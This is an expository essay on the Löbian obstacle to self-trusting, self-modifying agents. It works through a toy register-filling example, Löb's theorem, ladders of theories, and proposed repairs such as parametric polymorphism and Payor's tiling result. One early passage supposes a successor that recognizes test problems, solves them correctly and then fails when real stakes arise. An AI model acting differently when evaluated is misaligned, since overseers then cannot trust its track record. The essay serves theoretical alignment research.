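A valid proof can also lead a predecessor to accept a successor that will fail. Take again the consistent but unsound theory, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". Suppose a successor would write (3,5) in the registers, search through every proof in Peano arithmetic, and change the numbers to (2,6) when it found a proof of a contradiction. A predecessor that reasons in the enlarged theory can prove that the search will succeed and the registers will end up at (2,6), so it builds the successor. The search never ends, the registers stay at (3,5), and the predecessor loses $1000.

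The predecessor reasoned correctly, but its proof was only as reliable as its theory, which included an axiom no sensible designer would choose.

Evidence can mislead as well, especially when the successor is intelligent. Demski notes in *Abram Demski*, a page on the website of the research mentoring program MATS, that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. A machine that had learned to recognize test problems could solve all 1,000 of them and still write (3,5) when real money was at stake. A predecessor that relied on this record would trust a bad successor despite having good evidence.

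### Same goal or changed goal, licensed or not

Licensing makes trust a decision. A predecessor licenses a successor when the predecessor's decision rule permits building that successor. In the table below, the rule is trust by proof, and the predecessor wants a sum of 8 and a product of 12.

| | The predecessor licenses it | The predecessor does not license it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same goal** | The machine's code is open, and it checks every pair before writing. | The same machine is in a sealed case, so the predecessor can prove nothing about it. |
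| **Changed goal** | The machine wants only to collect a fee, but its open code has the same final check. | A fault has changed the 12 to a 15, so the machine looks for 3 and 5. |

The two machines in the top row are identical. Opening the case changes what the predecessor can prove without changing the machine's goal. A different rule could also change the decision, since a predecessor that accepted a record of 1,000 correct answers could license the sealed machine without opening it.

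The fee-seeking machine's goal doesn't depend on which numbers are in the registers. Its predecessor can still license it, because the proof depends on the final check and not on the machine's goal. People often make similar arrangements. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of investors who use a financial adviser despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill makes up for the difference in interests.

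This works because the task is limited. Herrmann and colleagues also prove that if a predecessor prefers to hand over every decision in a sufficiently wide range, the two agents must be almost perfectly aligned. That is, if the predecessor learned the successor's beliefs and utilities and then preferred one action to another, the successor would have to prefer it too. A license that broad implies a close match, at least between the predecessor and the successor as the predecessor pictures it, but a license to fill two registers does not. A close match doesn't guarantee a license either, because a predecessor that requires a proof cannot license the machine in the sealed case, however closely their goals match.

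## Why the Löbian obstacle blocks permission to build and does not change the goal

An agent that acts only on proof can lack permission to build a successor even after checking that the successor's program is identical to its own. The copy has the same goal as the agent, such as a sum of 8 and a product of 12, but the agent has no proof that the copy's actions will achieve it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) identified the missing step in the agent's reasoning. Their argument is easy to misread, and *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* reports that its writer was "confidently wrong for at least one month" about it.

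### The argument line by line

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the predecessor A1 and the successor A0, so the numbers count down from one generation to the next. Both agents reason in the theory T. Their environment is fully known, deterministic and closed, so nothing unexpected can spoil a plan that either agent has correctly proved will work.

As before, b̄ is the statement that A1 builds A0. For any action c that A0 could take, let c̄ be the statement that A0 carries it out. A1 may build A0 if it can establish

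T ⊢ b̄ → (G or ∅).

The natural argument for this has three premises about what happens once A0 exists:

1. **Design.** A0 carries out an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. In symbols, c̄ → □(c̄ → G), for every c.
2. **Soundness.** Whatever A0 proves is true. Since A0 reasons in T, this is the soundness schema □φ → φ, for every φ.
3. **Default.** If A0 does nothing, the result is ∅.

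From these premises A1 can reason as follows:

4. Suppose A1 builds A0. Then A0 either carries out some action c or does nothing.
5. If it carries out c, the design premise gives □(c̄ → G).
6. The soundness premise, with c̄ → G in place of φ, turns this into c̄ → G.
7. A0 has carried out c, so G holds.
8. If A0 does nothing, the default premise gives ∅.
9. Therefore b̄ → (G or ∅).

The reasoning is valid, and it respects the Vingean principle because A1 never needs to know which action c is. But A1's rule requires a proof of line 9 in T, so A1 has to prove each premise in T, even if all the premises are true.

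The default premise is a simple fact about the environment. A1 can prove the design premise by inspecting A0's program. The part that searches for proofs may be impossible to follow, but A0 passes every proof it finds to a short checking routine, which allows an action only if the proof is correct and ends in c̄ → G. A1 only has to understand the checking routine. (A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* points out that reasoning of this kind assumes compilers without bugs and hardware that never glitches. In a fully known environment, A1 can take that for granted.)

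The argument uses the shared goal in the design premise. A0's checking routine requires a proof of G, which is also A1's goal, so line 7 gives the right goal. The soundness premise is about T and would be the same if the agents had a different goal.

### Where the proof fails

A1 cannot prove the soundness premise. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, and A1 needs the premise for actions it has not examined.

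The obstacle remains even if A0 proves only statements of the form "this pair is a solution" and writes a pair in the registers once it has such a proof. Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, calls it "maximally pessimistic" to assume that A0 might come up with any formula at all. But under the narrower assumption, A1 must still rule out A0 writing the wrong pair (3,5). If T were inconsistent, it would prove that (3,5) is a solution, and A0 would write it. T cannot prove its own consistency, so A1 cannot rule this out, and one wrong pair is enough to block permission to build A0.

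Being good at algebra wouldn't help A1. It may know that (2,6) and (6,2) are the only solutions and still be unable to prove that A0 will write either one of them or nothing.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

The theorem says that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and similar theories:

- (a) If T proves α, then T proves □α.
- (b) T proves □(α → β) → (□α → □β). In words, if an implication and its "if" part are both provable, so is its "then" part.
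- (c) T proves □α → □□α, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

It also uses a self-referring sentence. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct, for any φ, a sentence ψ that amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | This is how ψ was constructed. |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so fact (a) applies. |
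| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Fact (b), applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Fact (b) again, inside line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Fact (c) |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1. |
| 9 | □ψ | Line 8 and fact (a) |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The assumption comes in only at line 7. Up to that point, T has shown that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The assumption lets T go from "φ has a proof" to φ, and T can then use the self-reference in ψ to complete the proof of φ.

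The ten-line proof does not depend on the meaning of φ, which could be about registers, paper clips or prime numbers. The theorem therefore applies in the same way whatever goal an agent has.

If □ meant "it is true that" instead of "it is provable that", the assumption □φ → φ would be obvious for every φ, and the same ten lines would prove any statement, which is Curry's paradox. A letter to the editors of Inference agrees with the philosopher Graham Priest that both derivations should fail because they are so alike. Blocking Löb's proof in this way would require weakening the ordinary rules of logic, which T keeps.

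The proof also shows why A1 can't adopt its own soundness as an axiom. If A1's system contained □φ → φ for every φ, where □ covers proofs that use these new axioms, the same ten lines would prove that (3,5) is a solution. The system would be inconsistent, so A1 would have permission to build anything.

### Four changes to the example

Four variations on the register example show that the obstacle is not a problem with goals. Giving the agents a different shared goal does not avoid it, and removing it does not require a change of goal. In the original example, both agents reason in T and want a sum of 8 and a product of 12.

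| What changes | Does A0 demand proof of A1's goal? | Can A1 prove that A0's conclusions are true? | May A1 build A0, or let it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents want a product of 15. | Yes | No | No |
| A0 shows A1 its proof before writing. | Yes | Yes, for that pair | Yes |
| A1 has a stronger theory. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A0 has a weaker theory and wants a product of 15. | No | Yes | No |

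If both agents instead want a sum of 8 and a product of 15, the solutions are (3,5) and (5,3). A1 can check that A0 demands proof of the new goal, but it cannot prove that A0 won't write (2,6), which is now a wrong pair. The only exceptions are goals that A0 cannot fail to achieve. If the goal were just for each register to hold some number, T could prove directly that whatever A0 writes will achieve it, and A1 wouldn't need the soundness premise.

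Suppose A0 finds (2,6) and sends A1 the pair and its proof before writing anything. A1 checks the proof line by line and lets A0 go ahead. Abram Demski, in the comments on Rogers's post, explains that the obstacle concerns trusting proofs before seeing them, so it doesn't arise for an agent that can simulate everything its successor will do. However, A1 has then approved only one action rather than a successor, so it must stay around to approve the next action, which it can't do if it has overwritten itself with A0.

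Suppose A1 reasons in a stronger theory T′, which is T plus the soundness schema for T, while A0 still reasons in T. If T is sound, so is T′. The soundness premise is now one of A1's axioms, so A1 can complete the argument for building A0. A0's program and goal are exactly what they were when A1 reasoned in T and had to reject it.

For the registers, A1 needs only one new axiom, that T is consistent. T can refute every wrong pair by arithmetic, so a proof in T that a wrong pair was a solution would give a contradiction. If the goal instead depends on whether some search ever ends, knowing that A0's theory is consistent is not enough, because a consistent theory can still be wrong about which searches succeed.

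The stronger theory helps A1 but not A0. A0 still faces the original problem if it wants to build a copy of itself, so trust can run out over several generations.

**A weaker theory and an incompatible goal for A0.** Suppose T is Peano arithmetic, which can prove the soundness schema for any finite selection of its own axioms, but not for all of them together. Let A0 reason from such a selection and want a product of 15, while A1 still wants 12. A1 can prove that all of A0's conclusions are true. But line 5 now gives a proof that the action achieves a product of 15, so G no longer follows at line 7. A1 can even prove that any pair A0 writes will violate A1's goal and lose A1 $1000.

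### What an agent does when it can't get the proof

An agent that follows the rule can decline to build. A1 then leaves the registers at 0 and passes up $20, but its goal is still a sum of 8 and a product of 12.

A1 can also build a successor, A0, with a weaker theory, provided the two agents have the same goal. If A1 uses all of Peano arithmetic and A0 uses a suitable finite selection of its axioms, A1 can prove all three premises. The weaker theory is no handicap for this task, since a few axioms are enough to prove that 2 × 6 = 12. It becomes a problem when A0 builds a successor too, because A0 has to choose a still weaker theory for it.

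Sometimes A1 can avoid the soundness premise, as with the machine that checks each pair before writing it. This works well when results are easy to check in advance, but the results of actions with long-term consequences rarely are.

None of these responses changes A1's goal. The obstacle can contribute to goal drift only indirectly, if an agent that doesn't strictly require proof builds a successor without one. Suppose A1's designers tell it to build A0 by Friday whether or not it has finished the proof. On Friday the proof is unfinished, so A1 builds A0 unchecked. A fault during construction changes the 12 to a 15, and nobody notices.

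Competition could create this kind of pressure. Christiano's essay on Arbital describes a worry that careful developers will wait until they are very confident in a new design, while their competitors move ahead and let their systems' values change over time. Christiano doubts that this is a strong reason to work on the problem early, since AI systems with human-level reasoning could do much of the work. The worry also applies to any demand for very high confidence, with or without formal proof.

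Löb's theorem prevents A1 from proving the soundness premise, but even on Friday A1 could still have inspected the finished A0 and seen that its checking routine required a product of 15. If A1 had found the right goal there, the remaining risk would have been that T proves something false and A0 acts on it. That could also cost $1000, but A0 would lose the money while pursuing the right goal.

### Descriptions that combine the two problems

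The LessWrong wiki entry on tiling agents is about successors keeping similar goals, but it uses "Löbian obstacle" to mean the lack of a proof that the successors' conclusions will be true. If trust meant having such a proof, A1 would not trust an exact copy of itself, but it would trust the A0 that reasons in a weaker theory and wants a product of 15, even though their goals are incompatible.

Christiano's essay begins with a definition that also covers both problems. The task is to build an agent that rationally pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably pursues the same goal afterward. Christiano then identifies the key difficulty as the agent's inability to formally trust its own reasoning. This explains why the agent might not be willing to modify itself, but not why its goal would change if it did. An agent can meet either requirement without the other, since one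 that never modifies itself keeps its goal, while one that rewrites itself at random is willing but probably won't keep its goal for long.

Christiano also asks why an agent without this kind of trust should think its own continued existence is valuable. This question is also about approval. An agent that couldn't answer it might switch itself off, but its goal would not have changed.

### Can an agent trust its logic from the outside?

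Rogers thinks the obstacle comes from treating an agent as if it were only a formal system. The symbols of a logic have no meaning until something connects them with the world. For instance, the symbol "2" in the register agent has to stand for an actual state of a memory cell. Whether an agent's proofs lead to truths depends on this connection, which logicians call a semantics. Rogers's example is a chess program that lacks the rule for castling. It may reason flawlessly from the rules it has and still reach false conclusions about a game, and Löb's theorem isn't needed to explain these errors.

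On this view, any agent that acts on its proofs already believes that they lead to truths, but it holds this belief outside its logic. It can extend the same belief to proofs that other agents find. Rogers suggests that an agent start with a tentative belief in its logic, test it against the world, and make changes when it fails. According to Rogers, allowing for such beliefs "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

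Rogers is right that A1's rule is odd. It lets A1 write (2,6) based on a proof in T, without first proving that T is sound, but doesn't let A1 build a machine that would do the same thing for the same reason. Demski accepts that a simple logical agent acts on its own axioms without explicitly endorsing them, but must endorse another agent's axioms before relying on that agent. Rogers considers this a defect in the definition of trust, since an agent ought to be able to trust itself.

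Demski's main objection is that Rogers doesn't say what the agent does with its outside belief. Demski replies that if A1 uses the belief when deciding what to build, it in effect has a larger system, L′, made up of its original logic L and the belief that L is sound. A1 can now trust a successor that uses only L. But a successor of the same design as A1 would also rely on the outside belief, and A1 has no grounds for thinking that L′ is sound. So A1 still can't trust an agent like itself, which is the same result as giving it a stronger theory.

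Rogers had argued that the belief must stay outside the logic because adding it as an axiom would make the system inconsistent. Demski pointed out that adding "L is sound" keeps the system consistent if L is in fact sound. The inconsistency comes from an axiom that declares the whole enlarged system sound, including the axiom itself. Rogers accepted the correction.

The other possibility is that the belief plays no part in A1's decisions. Rogers says at one point that the agent reasons as before, and the only difference is that nobody requires it to prove its logic sound. But if A1 keeps the 2013 rule, the belief doesn't affect what it may build. Demski compares the belief to something the agent carries in its back pocket, and repeatedly asks for a sketch of an agent that would behave differently.

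Later in the discussion, Rogers proposes that both agents accept only proofs in L, whatever else they believe. The successor could hold inconsistent beliefs, as long as the proofs it produced were valid. Demski objects that this either makes the successor less capable than its builder or, if the builder is under the same restriction, leaves the builder unable to delegate. Another commenter suggests that Rogers wants an agent to be able to delegate the search for proofs it can check, while Demski wants it to be able to delegate open-ended decisions. The 2013 rule already allows an agent to delegate the search for checkable proofs, as when A0 shows A1 its proof before writing.

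Demski eventually conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, because the 2013 paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. This seems right, since the theorem limits what an agent can prove, and designers can build agents that don't demand proof. The theorem doesn't rule out trust by evidence, where an agent relies on its logic because the logic has worked well so far. But the agent's designers would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and Rogers doesn't give a rule for this. The proposal therefore gives a reason to replace A1's criterion of action, but doesn't show how A1 could meet it.

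Neither side suggests that the obstacle changes A0's goal. Rogers treats the successor's goal as a separate problem. Even if a builder could guarantee that its successor reasons validly, it would still have to ensure that the successor acts on that reasoning in a way the builder approves of. Rogers calls this a general version of the alignment problem and says it would be "big news" if Löb's theorem had any bearing on it.

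## How trust runs out while the goal stays fixed, and what repairs cost

An agent that approves successors by proof can build one that reasons in a weaker theory than its own, but not one that reasons in the same theory. Over several generations the theories weaken until some agent can no longer approve any successor this way, even though every agent in the line has the same goal.

### A ladder of theories

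Start with a sound theory T, such as Peano arithmetic. T+1 is T plus the soundness schema for T, which makes it the same as the stronger theory T′ from the register example. T+2 is T plus the soundness schema for T+1, T+3 is T plus the soundness schema for T+2, and so on. Agents often have to reason about every number or every action at once, so on this ladder the schema also covers statements φ(n) about an unspecified number n:

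*For every n, if the theory proves φ(n), then φ(n).*

Each theory on the ladder proves everything that the theories below it prove. For example, if T+1 proves φ, then T+2 can verify that proof and apply the soundness schema for T+1 to get φ. If T is sound, so is every theory on the ladder.

An agent that reasons in T+2 can therefore license a successor that reasons in T+1 or T. Löb's theorem prevents it from licensing one that reasons in T+2. It can't license one that reasons in T+3 either, because T+3 proves everything T+2 proves, so a proof that T+3 is sound would also prove T+2 sound.

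Here is the longest line that can start from T+3:

| Generation | Goal | Theory | Successors it can license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | T+3 | Agents that reason in T+2, T+1 or T |
| 2 | G | T+2 | Agents that reason in T+1 or T |
| 3 | G | T+1 | Agents that reason in T |
| 4 | G | T | None on the ladder |

(If T is Peano arithmetic, the fourth agent could still build a successor that uses a finite selection of its axioms, but that successor would be weaker again.)

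Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give an example where the bottom rung of the ladder is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts seven rungs up can rewrite itself only seven times. Their agents treat keeping their code unchanged as one way of choosing the next version. Such an agent could use up its seven rungs without improving anything, because any plan that depends on its later decisions requires it to trust the version that will make them.

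The goal column of the table never changes, and the conditions for a license show why. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, considers agents that have a fallback plan and depart from it only with a proof that the departure is at least as good. Such an agent can license a successor if it can prove four things:

- The successor departs from its own fallback plan only with a proof that this gives at least as much expected utility, by the same utility function as the predecessor's.
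- The successor's fallback plan is at least as good as the predecessor's.
- The successor's theory is sound.
- The action really does install the successor.

Soares later relaxes the last condition to allow for accidents such as a cosmic ray corrupting the new program. An agent can check the utility function the same way in every generation, by reading the successor's code, and only the soundness condition uses up a rung.

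Fallenstein and Soares find the same difficulty in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. They also find, more strangely, that the machine can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself alone. Without the rewrite, it would keep using its present proof checker, and it can't prove that the theory behind this checker is consistent. An inconsistent theory would let it accept any plan, including, by luck, the best possible one.

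### Starting higher up

The first agent could instead start in a stronger theory, such as T+ω, which combines the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and every other T+n with n finite. An agent that reasons in T+ω can license a successor in T+5 or T+1,000,000, because T+ω contains the soundness schema for each of them, but it can't license another agent in T+ω.

The agent therefore has to pick a number, which can be as large as it likes but must be finite. If it picks a million, its successor can start a line of a million further agents, and then the line ends.

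Starting above T+ω doesn't stop trust from running out. An agent in T+(ω+1) can license a successor in T+ω, which must then pick a number as before. The labels ω and ω+1 are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones, and any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare this to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome, which shortens a little as a cell divides until the cell can't divide any more.

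### What the weaker theories can't prove

A weaker theory doesn't hinder the two registers, but some useful facts can be proved in one theory and not in the next weaker one. The best-known examples come from Goodstein sequences, which the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in the 1940s.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written using powers of 3, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. For example, 3 is 2 + 1, which becomes 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. Replacing this 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. There are no 4s left to replace, so each later step only subtracts 1, and the full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

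If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, but in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it cannot prove the general statement that all the sequences reach 0.

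If T is Peano arithmetic, T+1 can prove the general statement. T can prove that a certain recipe produces, for every n, a proof in T that the sequence starting from n reaches 0. T+1 can then use the soundness schema to conclude that the sequence does reach 0 for every n.

This can affect what an agent does. Suppose a machine has a light that comes on when the machine starts and goes off when a Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The goal is for the machine to run and the light to go off again. If the agent starts the machine, someone else then chooses the sequence's first number. The third agent in the table reasons in T+1, so it can prove that the light will go off whatever the number is, and it starts the machine. The fourth agent reasons in T, finds no proof, and leaves the machine alone, so the result is ∅.

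The fourth agent's goal hasn't changed, though an observer might think it had lost interest in the light. With the same goal, it would start the machine too if its designers gave it the soundness schema for T as an extra axiom.

As long as T is sound, every agent still guarantees G or ∅, but later agents can certify fewer actions, so ∅ may become more common. How much this matters depends on the task. Few practical tasks depend on facts as exotic as Goodstein's theorem, and a line of agents that only fills registers would lose only the ability to keep building successors. An agent that can foresee the end of the line could plan for it, for instance by making sure that its last successor will never need replacing.

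### A sequence of theories that never ends

The ladder has a bottom because each theory refers to the one below it. Researchers have tried to remove the bottom with an endless sequence of theories, in which S₀ is Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for S₁, S₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for S₂, and so on. An agent that reasons in S₀ could then build a successor that reasons in S₁, which could build one that reasons in S₂, without ever reaching a last theory.

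This looks circular, since each definition depends on the next and there is no last one. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. Unfortunately, in the simple version above, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. To see why, take the claim "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and add it to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The enlarged theory can reason as follows:

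1. Some theory Sₙ in the sequence is consistent.
2. Sₙ proves that the next theory is consistent, so Sₙ proves the claim.
3. Sₙ also contains Peano arithmetic. Since Sₙ is consistent, Peano arithmetic and the claim are consistent together.

The enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic disproves the claim. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) give the general result in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* and credit it to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If a program can list an infinite sequence of theories, and Peano arithmetic can prove that each theory proves the next one consistent, then the theories can't all be consistent.

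Herreshoff's version, in the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky, avoids this by adding a condition. Sₙ contains the soundness schema for the next theory only if none of the numbers up to n is the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Otherwise, Sₙ is just Peano arithmetic. If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, the condition holds for every n. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can prove that it holds by checking the numbers up to n, so each theory proves that the next one is sound. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. The reasoning above therefore fails at its second step.

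The new theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, so that the alarm goes off at some number n. Then Sₙ is plain Peano arithmetic, the theory before it is one rung up the ladder, and S₀ is n rungs up. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If S₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

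Each agent in this line has the same goal as its predecessor and can always license a successor, but it falsely believes that the alarm will go off one day, because its theory proves this. If the theory didn't prove it, one could consistently add the statement "the alarm never goes off", and the three steps above show that adding it leads to a contradiction. So every agent also wrongly believes that its line will eventually be reduced to plain Peano arithmetic and then end.

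This belief could do harm. Like the predecessor that lost $1000 by relying on a false axiom, an agent that reasons in S₀ would build a machine that wrote (3,5) and corrected it only if it found a contradiction in ZFC. Endless trust also allows the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a task to the next and none ever does it.

A cleverer construction wouldn't remove the false beliefs. Łełyk and Walsh discuss an endless sequence of theories by the logician Albert Visser, which uses the same kind of alarm. These theories are not 1-consistent, meaning each proves that some search will succeed when it never does. They also restate a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh about a stronger property, 2-consistency. A 2-consistent theory proves no false statements of the form "there is some x such that, for every y, …", where a computer can check the rest for any given x and y. "There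 is a time after which the light stays off" has this form. According to the theorem, no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

A theory that contains the full soundness schema for the next theory also proves that the next theory is 2-consistent. So if a program can list an endless sequence of such theories, none of them can be sound. If one were, the next would be sound too, and so would every theory after it, which would give the kind of sequence that the theorem rules out.

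Łełyk and Walsh do find endless sequences of 2-consistent theories when they drop the requirement that a program can list the theories. Such sequences are of little use to an agent that has to compute which theory to give its successor.

### True theories for a narrower range of goals

The theorem leaves room for agents that ask for less than full soundness. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note on work done with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, keeps the alarm but replaces the soundness schema with one statement. In this sequence, Rₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom:

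*If n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Rₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

The argument for the consistency of Herreshoff's theories also applies here, so all the theories in this sequence are consistent if ZFC is. The added axioms are then true, and so is everything the theories prove. An agent in this line doesn't believe that its line will end.

For some goals, a predecessor can trust its successor's proofs if it knows only that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the goal is that nobody ever destroys the world, and that a computer could work out from a description of the world whether the world still exists at any given time. The successor proves that an action is safe in this sense. If that were false, the world would be gone at some particular time. The successor's theory could prove this by calculation, so it would prove both that the action is safe and that it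 isn't. The predecessor knows that the theory is consistent, so it can conclude that the action is safe.

Consistency is enough for the registers too, but not for the light on the Goodstein machine. If a successor wrongly proved that the light would go off, no calculation could ever show the mistake, because the light might always go off later.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up utility over time and discount the future. Take an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 whose total utility can't exceed 10. After the first 44 steps, everything still to come is worth less than 0.1. So if an action is worse than the fallback plan, a finite calculation will eventually show it, because the remaining steps will be worth too little to make up the difference. The claim that the action is at least as good then has the same form as the claim that the world is never destroyed.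 The extension requires computable utilities and doesn't help an agent that doesn't discount the future.

Fallenstein also shows that the line doesn't keep losing strength the way the ladder does. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal. Along this sequence the ordinal can never go up and can go down only finitely many times, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure. Each theory still proves that the next one is consistent, which the next one can't prove.

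### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's other repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation reason in the same theory. The theory, T_κ, is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms leave open. In place of the soundness schema, it has this axiom for every statement φ:

*If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

An agent can rely on what T_κ proves about κ, but only after replacing κ with κ − 1. This small loss avoids the contradiction that Löb's theorem would otherwise produce. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they require nothing. If κ is 1, they require only that T_κ be true when κ is 0, which it is. If κ is 2, they require that it be true when κ is 1, and so on.

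The agent's criterion for acting also changes, from a proof that the action achieves G to a proof that the world will be safe for κ steps. Suppose a predecessor wants to build a successor with the same theory and criterion, and that building it takes one safe step. The successor will act only if T_κ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps. From this, the predecessor concludes that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor is built, and the building step brings the total to κ. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor, so the sequence can continue indefinitely.

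This repair weakens the goal instead of the theory, because by its own standard the agent doesn't care what happens after step κ. An agent that knew the value of κ might do something that causes a disaster just after that step, but this agent doesn't know it. If an action would destroy the world at step 1,000, then "the world is safe for κ steps" is false when κ is 1,000. T_κ is true for every value of κ, so it can't prove that the action is safe, and the agent won't take it. A designer reasoning from outside the system can see that any action the agent takes is safe for any number of steps.

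The restriction is more serious for goals that can't be divided into steps. "Nobody destroys the world" can become "nobody destroys it in the first κ steps". "The light goes off eventually" has no such version, because the light may be on for the first κ steps and go off later. Designers could set a deadline, such as a thousand steps, but that would be a different goal, and one that is impossible to meet for the Goodstein sequence that starts from 4.

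### A separate rule for internal changes

Designers could also leave the theory and the goal as they are and give the agent two rules. It would still need a proof that an action achieves G before acting in the outside world, but to change its own program, it would need only a proof that the new program follows the same two rules. Because A1 can inspect the new program's checking routine, it could then overwrite itself with an exact copy, or with a version that searches for proofs faster, without ever proving that T is sound.

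This rule preserves the goal, because the new program must still demand proofs of G. But the agent's trust in its next version doesn't rest on proof. It still can't prove that this version will bring about G or ∅, and it goes ahead because its designers have told it to proceed without that proof. That may be reasonable if the designers have good grounds for believing that T is sound.

However, the rule depends on a line between the agent and the rest of the world. An agent can get the same results by overwriting its own program or by building a second machine that runs the new program, but the rule would permit only the first. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving system may want to spread itself over many computers, so that no single machine is the agent. It would then be unclear whether starting a new computer was an internal change. Partly for this reason, their formalism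 treats changing one's code like any other action.

The obstacle also arises with ordinary actions. Suppose the agent can earn $20 only by buying a tool and then using it correctly. Buying the tool is an action in the outside world, so the agent needs a proof that it will lead to G. Whether it does depends on what the agent does next, and unless the agent can work out its next action in advance, it has to rely on its own future proofs, which the special rule doesn't cover.

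### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes the property that a predecessor has to prove. It uses a puzzle from an earlier online discussion, in which a program is either asked whether it would like some chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether to accept that program as a successor. The designer wants the program to say yes to the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, but every later program in the line must also say yes to the chocolate.

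Payor begins with the natural definition. A program X is good if, in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with X, every program takes the chocolate. The original program takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y only if T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof in T of:

*For every Y, □(Y is good) → Y is good.*

Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. Then "Y is good" is false, so the statement implies that T doesn't prove "Y is good", and hence that T is consistent. A consistent T can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the statement either. The program therefore rejects its own copy, even though the copy would always take the chocolate.

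The revised definition adds one more "provably". X is now good if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good in this same new sense. The revised program accepts a successor when T proves that the successor meets the new definition. To accept a copy of itself, it needs:

*For every Y, □(Y is good) → □(Y is good).*

This is trivially true, so the program accepts its copy. The two programs respond to some other candidates as follows, assuming that T is sound:

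| Candidate successor | Original program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the chocolate and rejects every successor | Accepts | Accepts |
| Refuses the chocolate | Rejects | Rejects |
| A copy of the original program | Rejects | Accepts |
| A copy of the revised program | Rejects | Accepts |
| Takes the chocolate and accepts any successor for which T proves that a proof of goodness exists | Rejects | Rejects |

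The goal hasn't changed, since a good program still has to take the chocolate, and the theory doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next. But the program loses part of the guarantee. It has proved that its successor will take the chocolate, but about the successor's successor it has proved only that T will contain a proof that it will too. Somebody who believes that T is sound can conclude that every program in the line takes the chocolate. The program itself can't draw this conclusion, and the new definition doesn't require it to.

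Unlike the separate rule for internal changes, this method doesn't depend on where the successor runs, and it can accept successors with a different design. A commenter on the post worried that the new self-referential definition might have many solutions, and that programs using different ones would reject each other. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent, which helps the agents trust one another.

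Payor suspects that the original program fails because it looks for a single proof, of fixed length, that later proofs of every length can be trusted. The revised program only has to show that a proof about each new successor will exist when that successor comes along. Payor offers this as a working theory, says the basic idea goes back at least 13 years, and describes the result as brittle.

The last row of the table shows how brittle it is. That candidate differs from the revised program only in that it looks for a proof that a proof exists, instead of the proof itself. If T is sound, the two accept exactly the same successors, so the candidate is just as safe. To accept it, the revised program would have to infer "there is a proof" from "T proves that there is a proof". This inference is another instance of the soundness schema, which T can't prove.

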